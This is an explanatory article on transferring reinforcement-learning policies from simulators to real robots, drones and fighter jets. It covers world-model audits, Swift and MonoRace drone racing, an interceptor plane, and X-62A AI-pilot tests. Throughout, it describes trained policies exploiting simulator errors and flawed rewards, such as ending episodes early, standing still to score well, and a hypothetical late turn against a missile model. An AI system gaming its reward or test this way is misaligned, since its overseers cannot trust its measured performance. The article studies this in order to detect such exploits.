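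Developers usually test a learned simulator on held-out recordings, which are episodes they set aside during training. The rebuilt simulators passed this test. But the held-out episodes showed the same robot trotting in the same way as in the training data, again with no falls, so a simulator could pass without being able to predict falls.

The policies then produced states and commands that were, by Singh's measure, 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original researchers' policy. This is the weakness of average error described earlier.

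More data did not solve the problem in Singh's experiments. He generated 6 million steps of movement in his physics model, including random motions and the movements of failed policies. One simulator trained on this data predicted the physics more accurately than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. Yet when he ran the original researchers' reliable policy in it, the simulated robot fell in 39 per cent of episodes, although the same policy never caused a fall in the released simulator.

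Singh also trained a policy inside a less-trained version of this simulator that did penalize uncertain predictions. The penalty outweighed the reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately. He blames some of these failures on his own design, including too little training and badly scaled data, so they don't prove that broader data cannot work.

In a more careful experiment, Singh started from the released simulator, which was known to produce walking policies. He made 18 copies and trained each a little further on data from his physics model. Every copy became more accurate at predicting 1 and 8 steps ahead, but 13 then produced policies that failed to walk properly. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause this, and he does not know why.

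The most promising check was to run the trusted walking policy inside each simulator and see how well it followed its commands. This ranked the 19 simulators (the released one and its 18 copies) much better than short-range accuracy did. But all 19 came from the same original, so the check may have measured only how much each copy differed from it. The check also requires a policy that already works, which the builders of a first simulator may not have.

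Singh also had to correct his scoring. In one comparison of nine simulators, the policies from the two most damaged ones stood still. Because they never fell, their simulators ranked third and fourth. The test's reward was flawed, so he replaced the score with one that gave almost no credit for standing.

The audit shows that a simulator can pass the usual accuracy test and still produce policies that fail every time. It doesn't contradict the original researchers' results on real robots, because it covers only one robot and one gait, and Singh's rebuilt simulators used about a thousandth as much data as the original.

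### Exploits on real robot arms

Tests on a real robot arm provide some evidence. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes training policies further inside learned simulators and then testing them on the arm. In several runs with the comparison simulators, the policies came to rely on false predictions, and their success rate on the real arm fell while their simulated reward rose. The effect was strongest when a policy kept returning to a few situations with high predicted reward. Training in the project's own simulator, which learned from a robot's unsupervised play, improved performance on the real arm.

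*DexWAC* (2026) describes a similar risk in delicate handling tasks. With only 50 recorded attempts per task, its learned simulator could not cover every way a hand might touch an object. Further training raised average success from 65.5 to 67.75 per cent, but the paper warns that longer training may increasingly reward physically impossible outcomes. The problem was worse when the system generated several actions and chose the one with the best predicted result, which favours overestimates, as in the example of the 10,000 policies.

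Despite these problems, training in a learned simulator can still improve a policy, at least if training stops before the policy finds the simulator's worst errors. *GroundedDream* (2026) trained a simulator on 80 recordings of a real two-armed robot, then corrected its predicted motion. Policies trained in the corrected simulator succeeded 20 percentage points more often on the real robot than the policy they started from. Even training in the uncorrected version brought a gain of 8 points.

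Another approach is to train the simulator on failed actions as well as successful ones. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered recordings of successful actions, for example by making a gripper let go too early. They then carried out the altered actions to see which failed, and trained existing simulators on the results. In tests on a real arm that moved a cup, simulators trained only on successes predicted an outcome closer to success for 90 per cent of the failing actions. Training on failures as well cut this to 33 per cent.

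On one set of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues reduced this false optimism from 80 to 30 per cent, but the share of successful actions that the simulator wrongly marked as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent. A policy trained in such a simulator may avoid some actions that would work.

### Keeping a policy where the simulator was checked

The fish experiment suggests that developers could instead accept the simulator's errors and keep the policy away from them. Maloney and colleagues argue that a simulator has to be accurate only for the motions its controller can produce. Their pool results fit this view, since the fish still swam to many of its targets even though the simulated motor was badly wrong and the simulated water had no swirls.

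For the fish, the boundary was a single number, the frequency of the tail. A learned simulator has no such obvious boundary, so developers often estimate one from disagreement between networks. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, the follow-up to the system that Singh audited, trained five prediction networks on the same data. Where the data are plentiful, the five should agree, and where they are guessing, their predictions should differ. The policy's reward at each step becomes:

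adjusted reward = r − λu

Here r is the ordinary reward, u is the disagreement between the networks, and λ is the weight on that disagreement. Suppose that walking earns 1 point per step with a disagreement of 0.6, a false shortcut earns 2 points with a disagreement of 1.8, and standing still earns 0 points with a disagreement of 0.

| λ | Walking | False shortcut | Standing still | Best choice |
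|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | False shortcut |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | Walking |
| 2 | −0.2 | −1.6 | 0 | Standing still |

Li and colleagues found this pattern with ANYmal D. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the learned simulator but failed badly outside it, with collisions or no walking. With λ at 2 or above, the robot often stood still or made only small, useless movements. A λ of 1 worked well. They also trained a policy on about an hour of data from the real robot and ran it on the robot, but they needed extra simulated data to make training fully stable.

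The right λ depends on how well disagreement tracks the true error. In the released simulator, Singh found that disagreement ranked predictions well by accuracy but greatly understated their errors. To cover the errors about two-thirds of the time, he had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 for predictions one step ahead and by 31 for predictions 100 steps ahead. No single λ can correct for both. In the example above, if the networks' disagreement about the shortcut were 0.9 instead of 1.8, the shortcut would win even with λ at 1.

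Restricting the fish's tail movements also limits what it can do. The fish missed all four targets that lay to its side and slightly behind, because it could not turn tightly enough in that pool. This was partly because the researchers had accidentally set its turning range to less than a fifth of the value used in training. But they acknowledge that the generator may also make the fish less agile. It rules out every fast tail movement, including any that would have worked in real water, because nobody had measured how the water behaves at those frequencies. Further measurements could widen the permitted range.

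Developers could confine a fighter policy in the same way, to the speeds and turn rates that flight tests have covered. This would protect against errors in the flight model, but not against a simulated gun that hits too easily or a missing penalty for collisions. Falco's head-on attacks did not depend on extreme flying, so only a separate limit on how close it could get to its opponent would have prevented them. An opponent can also exploit the limits, as Banger tried to do with the altitude floor. An enemy who learned a confined policy's other limits could exploit those too.

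## Drones trained in simulation: what successful transfer took

Racing drones have provided the strongest evidence that a policy trained in simulation can beat people in the real world. Racing is a demanding test because pilots win by flying at the limits of their machines, where airflow is hardest to model. Keeping a policy within measured speeds is therefore of little use, and a crash usually ends the race.

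### Swift against three champions

In the 2019 AlphaPilot competition, the two best autonomous drones took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete the course. Later drones came close to expert speed, but they relied on motion capture, in which cameras around the room track a drone's exact position. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) then presented Swift, a quadcopter that raced using only its own camera and motion sensors.

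The indoor track had seven square gates and a lap of 75 metres, and the first drone to complete three laps won. Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise and flew drones of the same weight, shape and power. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, or 15 of 25 in total. Its fastest race took 17.5 seconds, about half a second less than the best human time.

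Eight of Swift's ten losses were due to collisions, four with the other drone and four with a gate. Its policy received no information about the opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

Swift's policy receives an estimate of the drone's position, speed and orientation, together with the location of the next gate. It returns a total thrust and three rates of turn. The first round of training took 100 million simulated steps and 50 minutes on one workstation. Kaufmann and colleagues then corrected the simulator in four steps:

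1. They recorded three full flights of the policy on the real track, about 50 seconds in total, with motion capture supplying its position.
2. They compared the drone's real acceleration with the simulator's prediction, and its true position with the estimate from its own sensors.
3. They built a model of each set of errors and added both models to the simulator.
4. They trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator, then raced it with onboard sensors alone.

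The errors in acceleration were largely repeatable, so a simple lookup could correct them. For each simulated moment, the simulator finds the five most similar moments in the recording and averages their errors. If the real drone's acceleration in those five moments was 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres per second squared lower than predicted, the simulator subtracts 1.0 from its current prediction.

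The errors in estimated position were more random, because the estimate drifted differently on each flight. The researchers modelled them with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that can generate many plausible error histories from a few examples. Each history is smooth, so a simulated drone whose position estimate is off by 30 centimetres will still be off by a similar amount a moment later. A policy trained on many such histories cannot depend on exact position estimates.

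A lookup always returns five moments, even if none is very similar, so the retrained policy could have moved into situations where the correction was worthless. To check, the researchers recorded the retrained policy in flight and repeated the procedure. In simulation, the second round changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round seems to have been enough for this track.

The project used more than fifty seconds of real data. The simulator already contained an aerodynamic model fitted to flights on the same track, a battery model, and a copy of the drone's flight controller that predicted motor commands to within 1 per cent.

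To find out what the corrections contributed, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three alternatives: a policy without corrections, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path. All three completed the course in an idealised simulator with perfect information. None finished a lap once the researchers added either realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors. The alternatives did better when they also had the model of sensor errors, but only Swift completed the course reliably.

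These comparisons took place in simulation, and the "realistic" sensor errors came from the same model Swift had trained with. They therefore show that the alternatives were fragile, but not how each would have flown on the real track.

Swift's corrections were also specific to its drone, track and sensors. A change in lighting could make its vision fail, and it had not learned to recover from a crash. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* summarises a commentary in which the robotics researcher Guido de Croon listed wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other drones among the problems still to solve.

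### Measuring the drone, then varying the measurements

In April 2025 de Croon's group at Delft University of Technology won a race in Abu Dhabi with a drone that had one camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone reached 100 kilometres per hour and flew two laps of an 11-gate track in 16.56 seconds. It also beat three human world champions in a knockout contest. The official results give no finishing time for any of the three champions in those heats, or for either drone in the final, so staying in the air mattered as well as speed.

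The organisers banned motion capture, so the team could not measure errors against true positions as Swift's developers had. The team relied on system identification and domain randomization instead.

One of its measurements shows how system identification works. The drone carried its battery at the front and its computer at the rear, and this uneven weight affects how it tumbles. The team removed the propellers and threw the drone spinning through the air. Without propeller forces, the simulator's equation for roll reduces to:

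roll acceleration = J × pitch rate × yaw rate

The drone's gyroscope measured the rotation, and the team found that a J of −0.89 best fitted the measurements. Other parameters describe thrust, drag and how quickly the motors respond.

Domain randomization starts from these measured values. For each simulated flight, the program picks new ones at random from a range around them. With a range of ±50 per cent, J could be anywhere between −0.45 and −1.34. The policy has to fly well with all of these slightly different drones, and the hope is that the real one behaves like one of them. The Delft team trained several policies with different ranges and named each after its best real time in seconds:

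| Parameter | M16 | M17 | M23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller thrust | ±15% | ±40% | ±50% |
| Drag at low speed | ±20% | ±40% | ±50% |
| Maximum motor speed | ±15% | ±33% | ±40% |
| Motor response time | ±30% | ±50% | ±55% |

The slow M23 succeeded in 38 of its 43 real flights, and M17 in 5 of 7. The policies also had different rewards, so the table does not prove that wide ranges made M23 slow. But wide ranges generally limit performance, because a policy that must also work with weak motors and high drag cannot use a good drone's full capability.

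All of these policies flew without further training, although randomization had failed in the tests of Swift. It probably worked here because the Delft team varied a model based on measurements, with added terms for effects that become important at high speed, whereas the randomized policy in the Swift tests started from an idealised drone. The drone completed M16's fastest run even though some forces differed from the model by more than 30 per cent.

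### Crashes that the simulator did not predict

The Delft simulator predicted real completion times well but predicted crashes poorly. Every policy succeeded in about 90 per cent of simulated test flights, because the simulator did not model errors in the position estimate from the camera. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports a similar result. Two racing policies never crashed in simulation, but one failed much more often than the other on the real track. The more reliable policy had learned by racing against opponents, and its real speed was also closer to its simulated speed.

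One cause of the Delft crashes was the accelerometer, which could measure up to 16 g. Hard manoeuvres combined with vibration exceeded this limit, the readings became badly wrong, and the drone lost track of its position. M17 crashed in two of its first four flights. The engineers then made the drone predict its acceleration with the simulator's equations and use the prediction whenever the sensor reading differed greatly from it. M17 completed its other three flights.

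The simulator left out the sensor limit, and this fidelity gap hid the risk of hard manoeuvres during training. But it isn't useful to call the manoeuvres a simulator exploit, because they were still fast after the engineers fixed the position estimate.

Policies that fly directly from camera images face a larger gap between simulation and reality, because the simulator must also reproduce what the camera sees. *SkyDreamer* (2025) notes that earlier racing systems of this kind did some of their computing off the drone and capped thrust in software.

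### Which exploits randomization removes

With domain randomization, training favours the policy with the highest average score across all settings. Suppose sound flying earns 10 points at every setting, while an exploit earns 100 points if the simulated drone's mass is within 1 per cent of the measured value and 0 otherwise.

If the mass varies evenly by up to 30 per cent in either direction, the exploit works in one flight out of 30. It earns 3.3 points on average, so sound flying wins. If the mass varies by only 5 per cent, the exploit works in one flight out of five, earns 20 points on average and wins. In general, an exploit survives if:

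share of settings where it works × points when it works > points for sound flying

Widening the range of simulator settings doesn't change the score of an exploit that works at every setting, like the extreme braking in the carrier-landing program. A missing collision rule allows this kind of exploit, because no choice of mass, drag or thrust will make two simulated aircraft collide.

Even an exploit that needs an exact value can persist if the policy can detect when it will work. A policy with memory may infer the drone's mass from how it responds to the controls, then use the exploit in the one flight out of 30 where it works and fly soundly in the rest. This averages 13 points, more than sound flying alone. The real drone's mass is probably close to the measured value, so this policy would probably attempt the exploit on the real drone.

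Varying the simulator program as well as its parameters can help with faults that persist across the whole range of parameter values. For example, an AI can be trained in several air-combat simulators, although this does not help with anything they all omit.

### Adding the other drones

Randomization cannot repair every omission from a simulator. A racing policy that trains alone never encounters another drone in its way, however much the simulated mass and drag vary. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put four copies of such a policy into a simulated race. All four copies took the same racing line, and the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85 per cent.

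Adding opponents was not enough by itself. Four policies that trained together learned to take different lines and almost never collided with each other. But when each raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the course on average. Their ability to avoid collisions had depended on racing the partners they trained with, much as an exploit depends on a particular error in the simulated physics.

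The solution was to train policies in a league. In each round, a policy raced against its own earlier versions or a fixed pool of 20 others, including reckless ones that had trained alone. This cut the average crash rate from 78 to 23 per cent across simulated races with one to eight drones.

Geles and colleagues then flew the league policy, without further training, against Schaepper, who had raced Swift. In five one-on-one races, the policy always finished, while Schaepper completed 53 per cent of the distance on average. When he raced three autonomous drones at once, they averaged 92 per cent of the distance and he averaged 58 per cent. Flying alone, he was almost as fast, with a best lap of 5.19 seconds to the policy's 5.10, but he said falling behind early pushes human pilots into riskier flying.

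Motion capture gave the policy the position and speed of every drone, an important advantage over Schaepper, who had only the video from his own. This may also explain why modest randomization was enough. Thrust, drag and inertia varied by ±10 per cent and mass by ±5 per cent, with a control delay of up to 40 milliseconds.

The simulator also had to include downwash, the air that each drone pushes downwards. The researchers tested this with two real drones flying in circles, one 0.5 metres above the other. When the lower drone's policy had trained without downwash, the drone's height varied with its position behind the upper drone. When the policy had trained with even a coarse model of downwash, the drone sped up to escape the airflow and held its height steady.

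### An interceptor that flew through its target

Interception differs from drone racing because the target moves. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a policy to fly a 2.9-kilogram propeller plane in pursuit of other aircraft. They intend it as a cheap defence against long-range strike drones such as the Shahed. A program finds the target in the camera image, a filter estimates its distance and movement, and the policy sets the throttle and control surfaces.

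System identification took three flights, and the value for how fast lift grows with the wing's angle to the air depended heavily on how the researchers measured that angle. They got 1.34 in the first flight, when they relied on the autopilot's estimate of the angle, and 3.11 and 2.85 in the other two, when they measured it with a wind vane. They settled on 2.90.

The training schedule widened the randomization from 1 to 30 per cent over ten stages, but training ended in the ninth, at 25 per cent. The policy was therefore trained on values between about 2.2 and 3.6. If the researchers had relied on the first flight alone, the same percentage would have given a range of 1.0 to 1.7, which excludes both of the better measurements. Randomization can compensate for a moderate measurement error, but not for one so large that the range misses the true value.

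For the first successful tests, the researchers drew a stationary virtual target into the camera's data. According to the onboard video, the aircraft flew through it in five of six attempts. They then made the target fly a loop at 8 metres per second. The aircraft came within the required 3 metres in four of eight attempts, once as close as 0.3 metres. It missed by a few metres in two others, and the pilot aborted the remaining two when the aircraft steered away.

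Finally, the aircraft chased a real plane whose pilot was trying to evade it. Van Hamersveld and colleagues count three of the six attempts as successes, but pilots took over each time to prevent a collision. The target's flight log was corrupted, so the researchers estimated the distances from video frames as 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. The aircraft may have come closer after those frames, but the evidence does not show that it met the 3-metre standard. In another attempt it chased something else, perhaps a bird, because training had never included a false detection.

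These results come from one policy. The researchers trained more than 120 policies and describe only the one that succeeded in flight. They did not fly the conventional controllers that it generally outperformed in simulation.

### Mismatches that were not exploits

Earlier test flights had gone badly partly because the aircraft's software supplied flight data 10 to 20 times a second, while the policy had trained in simulation with 40 to 50 updates a second. At 30 metres per second, the aircraft travels 0.6 metres between updates at 50 per second, but 3 metres at 10 per second, which equals the permitted miss distance.

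The policy had learned sound pursuit but performed it worse with old information. This was not an exploit, because the policy had not learned a trick that relied on frequent updates. The researchers fixed the problem by speeding up the real data to match the simulator.

The second mismatch was that training episodes stopped as soon as the aircraft intercepted its target, but test flights continued. The aircraft therefore passed through the virtual target, lost sight of it and turned hard to find it again.

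Whether this is a fidelity gap depends on what the simulator represents. An armed interceptor would explode at that point, so the simulator matched the intended weapon but not the test flight. But training also stopped after a near miss, when a real interceptor would keep flying, so in that case the simulator matched neither.

The hard turn was not an exploit either. Training episodes ended at interception, so turning afterwards could not have earned any reward. The policy was probably applying a response it had learned for the chase, when losing sight of the target reduced its reward. An exploit would be an approach that scored well only because the episode ended, such as a dive that brought the aircraft close to the target but left it unable to recover from a miss.

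A third mismatch came from an input that recorded the time since the chase began. In flight, the policy ran continuously while the pilot switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the recorded time soon exceeded every value from training and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input, which had been no use to the policy.

### An error that made the simulator too hard

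After the flights, van Hamersveld and colleagues found a bug in their training program. Its calculations from the ground's point of view included a term that belongs only in calculations from the turning aircraft's point of view. This created a false force opposing every turn, which made turning about twice as hard in training as in reality.

This error was far larger than the randomization, yet the policy still intercepted targets in flight, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness. The direction of the error probably helped too, since the simulated aircraft turned more sluggishly than the real one. An equally large error in the other direction could have rewarded turns that the real aircraft cannot make.

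One habit remains unexplained. The policy swung the rudder back and forth, more strongly when the target seemed farther away, and did so both in simulation and in flight. The researchers tested several explanations:

- The swinging might help the filter judge distance, but it continued with a perfect simulated camera.
- It might help to find a lost target, but targets reappeared just as often without it.
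- It might act as a brake, but the aircraft's speed was much the same without it.
- It might be a product of the turning bug, but removing rudder control did less harm in the faulty simulator than in the corrected one.

A conventional rudder controller could replace the swinging without significantly reducing interceptions. The researchers suspect that the swinging increased some part of the reward, but could not confirm this. The case shows that a useless behaviour can appear in both simulation and reality.

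### When realism prevents learning

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue against trying to solve the gap problem by making the simulator as realistic as possible and randomizing whatever remains uncertain. Drawing on their work with Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, they say that excessive randomization makes policies overcautious and that realism can stop a policy from learning at all.

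Their argument about realism starts with how a walking policy learns. The policy sends target angles to the joints, and each motor applies a torque towards its target equal to a stiffness setting times the remaining angle. At first the targets are nearly random, which makes a light robot stutter. The stuttering turns into small steps that training can build on.

A large robot needs much stiffer joints to hold itself up. If every length grows by a factor c, mass grows by c³ and the required stiffness, which is proportional to mass times length, grows by c⁴. The available motor torque grows only by about c³. Doubling a robot's size therefore raises stiffness 16-fold but torque only 8-fold, so the same random error in a target angle uses up twice as large a share of the available torque. The motors soon reach their limits, and the policy learns little from its random attempts. Lower stiffness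 makes learning easier in simulation, but the resulting policy transfers poorly to the real robot.

Matching a simulator to a robot takes so much work that a team can rarely repeat it for another simulator, even one that is better for training. Morgenstein and colleagues call this "simulator lock-in".

Their remedy uses two simulators. Apollo's first policy learned to walk in an idealised simulator, with low stiffness and no joint friction, delays or torque limits. A second network learned to predict the robot's next pose. A new policy then learned to reproduce those poses in a carefully validated simulator with realistic motors. This policy ran on the real robot without further training.

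The first simulator has many gaps that a policy could exploit, such as unlimited torque. The second should filter out most motions that depend on them, because the new policy has to produce each movement with realistic motors. But it cannot filter out an exploit that also works in the second simulator, so the second simulator still needs thorough checks against the robot.

The Apollo paper gives no success rates and does not compare its method with training in the validated simulator alone. The drone projects offer some independent support for the method, because they also added realism gradually. Geles and colleagues began with double-sized gates and invisible opponents that could not collide. Van Hamersveld and colleagues began with a slow, nearby target and no wind, because they considered the full task too difficult to learn from scratch. They also say that randomization as wide as theirs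 reduces performance, and that they do not know whether their aircraft needed that much.

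## AI pilots in real fighters, with simulated weapons and opponents

When combat AI moves from a simulator to a real jet, the missiles, the hits and often the enemy are still simulated, because nobody will fire a live missile at a crewed fighter to test whether the AI can evade it. A racing drone, by contrast, can be tested completely, with real gates and real crashes.

### The first flights of the X-62A

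Most public tests have used one aircraft, the X-62A VISTA. It is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California, and engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. AI agents, the programmes' term for trained policies and the software around them, first flew it in December 2022.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December, shared by two programmes. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which had run the AlphaDogfight Trials, flew dogfights, while agents from AFRL's own programme fought beyond visual range. The opponents and weapons were all simulated.

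In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he says are to be expected. The announcement does not describe the differences. They probably came from the aircraft, the air or the timing of the onboard computers, since the opponents and weapons were still simulated.

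Those are also the parts that engineers can measure. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a model of the X-62A fitted to flight-test data. The model combines simple equations for different flight conditions and includes time delays. According to an official quoted by AFRL, data from X-62A flights goes back into the vehicle models as well as the AI.

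The jet's design makes it easy to carry a simulator on board. In a DARPA video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight-controls engineer for the aircraft, says that agents send it commands as if they were controlling its simulated model. Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, says in the same video that the team took a whole simulator laboratory and "crammed it into an F-16".

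### Dogfights with a person in the other jet

The Air Combat Evolution agents made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The War Zone reports that engineers reprogrammed them almost daily, and Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports changes to over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The count does not show how many of the changes corrected errors that came from the simulator, but the agents clearly did not transfer zero-shot from simulation to the aircraft.

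In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first in-air tests of AI against a human-piloted F-16 at close range. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the jets were just over a second from collision at their nearest distance of 2,000 feet.

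Putting a person in the other jet replaced a simulated opponent with a real one, so a policy fitted to a scripted opponent's habits could no longer rely on them. But nobody fired at the F-16, so hits still had to be judged without real shells. People also did some of the sensing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* quotes the test wing's spokesman as saying that in dogfights flown in 2024, human operators locked on to the targets while the AI flew the aircraft.

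Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time, and Kohler reports that none had to during the dogfights. Software "safety trips" also guarded against collisions and against flying outside permitted limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes another set of software limits, which the school flew in September 2024. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, writes in *Autonomy for the World* that a fight had to be broken off if an aircraft dropped below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, the minimum altitude was 1,000 feet, and Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision.

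Air is denser near the ground and a fighter handles differently there, so flights above 10,000 feet provide little evidence about the accuracy of the simulator's low-altitude physics. The separation rule also prevented the flights from testing how Falco's very close head-on attack would have ended.

Shield AI, which bought Falco's developer, Heron Systems, in 2021, describes one problem in flight. Pilots found that the AI closed too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance from the target, and engineers added it to the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately.

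Shield AI uses this case as an example of how simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one", but it does not say which part of the simulator was wrong. If the simulated gun hit too easily during a fast approach, the behaviour was a simulator exploit. If the reward did not account for the danger of a fast approach, it was a reward flaw. If the real jet was slower to respond than the simulated one, it was an ordinary loss of performance. The pilots' rule would help in all three cases, so the cause cannot be inferred from its success.

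Published results are also thin. Copp, in *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*, reported in 2024 that there had been about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight and that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone that the company's fighter AI wins 99.9 per cent of engagements, but the claim came without details of the opponents or of how many fights were real. Before live flights, the company expected its agents to kill the opponent in more than 90 per cent of fights they started on the offensive and to be killed in fewer than 10 per cent of those they started on the defensive. The same figures from live flights would directly measure how well performance transfers from simulation, but neither the company nor DARPA gives them in these accounts.

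### A real jet and an imaginary missile

Lockheed Martin's first AI to control the X-62A had the narrower task of escaping a missile fired from the ground. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with the company on the project, called Have Remy, throughout 2025. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that both the missile and the cockpit warning were simulated.

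The magazine Aerospace America gives the fullest account of the method. Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulators with domain randomization. The best advanced to more detailed simulators, and at least five reached the final stage, which consisted of half a dozen flights in the autumn of 2025.

Before each trial, the crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the jet against the simulated missile. The crew took back control once the jet had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

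The pilots were familiar with most of the manoeuvres, such as weaving or rolling upside down and pulling, but not all of them. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, recalled that to go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away instead of banking left and pulling, so the crew floated out of their seats. Fighters can generally pull much harder than they can push, so this is an odd way to make an urgent turn. The agent may have found a real advantage, a weakness in the missile model, or neither. As with the interceptor that kept swinging its rudder, a strange motion can carry over to a real aircraft without anyone knowing why the policy learned it.

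Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" after billions of simulated missions and more than 100 test points, or planned trials, in the air. It also mentions software for monitoring how closely the agents reproduced their simulated performance. That software should have produced the figures needed to judge the claim, but the company gives none. The participants who spoke to Aerospace America agreed that the agents had successfully moved from simulation to flight. They also stressed that the project was not about whether the AI avoided every missile, since escape was impossible in some scenarios.

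### What the flight test leaves unchecked

Let S(aircraft, missile) be the share of attacks that a policy survives, where the aircraft and the missile can each be simulated or real. Training measures S(sim, sim), a test such as Have Remy measures S(real, sim), and a war would measure S(real, real). The gap between training and war has two parts:

S(sim, sim) − S(real, real) = [S(sim, sim) − S(real, sim)] + [S(real, sim) − S(real, real)]

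The flight test measures the first bracket, which contains the errors in the flight model. More flights against a simulated missile will never reveal the second bracket, which contains the errors in the missile model.

Suppose that, as a shortcut, programmers made a simulated missile fly straight on whenever its seeker, the sensor that guides it, loses sight of the target even for a moment, without searching for it again. Suppose also that a hard turn begun two seconds before impact always breaks the simulated seeker's view. In those two seconds, an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second and turning at 9 g moves about 175 metres away from where it would otherwise have been, and the simulated missile misses by that distance.

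A real seeker might find the aircraft again after half a second, when the aircraft has moved only 11 metres from its old path. A missile that can turn at 40 g could then shift its path by about 440 metres in the remaining 1.5 seconds, ignoring any delay in its steering. It needs to shift by only 175 metres, so it would hit.

Now suppose that training compares this late turn with a sound evasive manoeuvre, with the following survival rates:

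| Manoeuvre | Simulated jet, simulated missile | Real jet, simulated missile | Real jet, real missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late turn | 95% | 90% | 20% |
| Sound evasion | 80% | 78% | 70% |

In training, the AI learns to favor the late turn. Performance drops by only five percentage points in the flight test, which looks like good transfer, and the late turn still ranks first. Only a test against a real missile, or a corrected model of one, would show that the turn exploits the simulator.

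Pilots watching from the cockpit might not notice anything wrong either. The pushing manoeuvre that surprised Wang's crew attracted attention because it was strange, but an exploit can look normal. A hard turn just before impact looks like a reasonable last resort, and a real F-16 can perform it.

Test flights can catch some exploits of a missile model if those exploits also depend on an error in the flight model. If the late turn worked only when it began within a particular tenth of a second, and the real jet took three-tenths of a second longer than the simulated one to start turning, the trick would mostly fail in the air. Engineers would see a large drop in performance and investigate. But they might only add the delay to the simulator and retrain the agent, which would learn to start its turn three-tenths of a second earlier, and the trick would work again. This kind of repair can happen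 quickly. Lockheed Martin says its engineers recreated the agents' real behaviour in simulation and delivered updates within hours.

Randomizing the simulated missile helps only if the faulty part of the simulation varies. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (Niu, Zhou and Xiong, 2025) tested a policy for a simulated F-16 against missiles with speeds of 800 to 1,400 metres per second and turning limits of 40 to 50 g, detected 5 to 15 kilometres away. The aircraft escaped 80.89 per cent of the time, and 85.06 per cent when it detected the missile beyond 8 kilometres. Varying speed, turning limit and distance would not remove the shortcut in the example, because a faster or more agile missile would still never search for a target it had lost.

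Air forces have long trained human pilots with simulated missile shots, and those pilots can learn bad habits too. But a pilot flies far fewer simulated engagements than an AI agent, and also learns from briefings, intelligence reports and other people's experience. Have Remy's agents trained on billions of missions, by Lockheed Martin's count, so they had far more opportunity to find a rare fault in the simulation. A pilot who found one might also recognise it as a fault.

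No published account describes an agent exploiting a missile model in any of these flights. The developers may have checked their agents against secret models based on real firings. Armed forces have good reason to keep secret how a seeker behaves when it loses its target, so outsiders cannot confirm or repeat any such checks. Outsiders also cannot tell from the accounts of Have Remy whether the simulated missile used in flight ran on the same code as the one used in training. If the two were independent, the flights were a better test than the example suggests, because a fault in one might be absent from the other.

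### A real target and a real sensor

The next project, HAVE HEAT, replaced a different part of the simulator. In April 2026, the X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which finds aircraft by their heat, and an agent used the pod's data to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the AI also locked on to the targets itself this time.

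Testing with a real sensor reveals whether a policy depends on perfect state information. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction well, but its images are noisy and a single sensor can only infer distance. A policy that relied on the exact distance would have steered badly against the T-38. If the 27 intercepts went as the company describes, the agent could cope with this sensor's errors, at least against this target.

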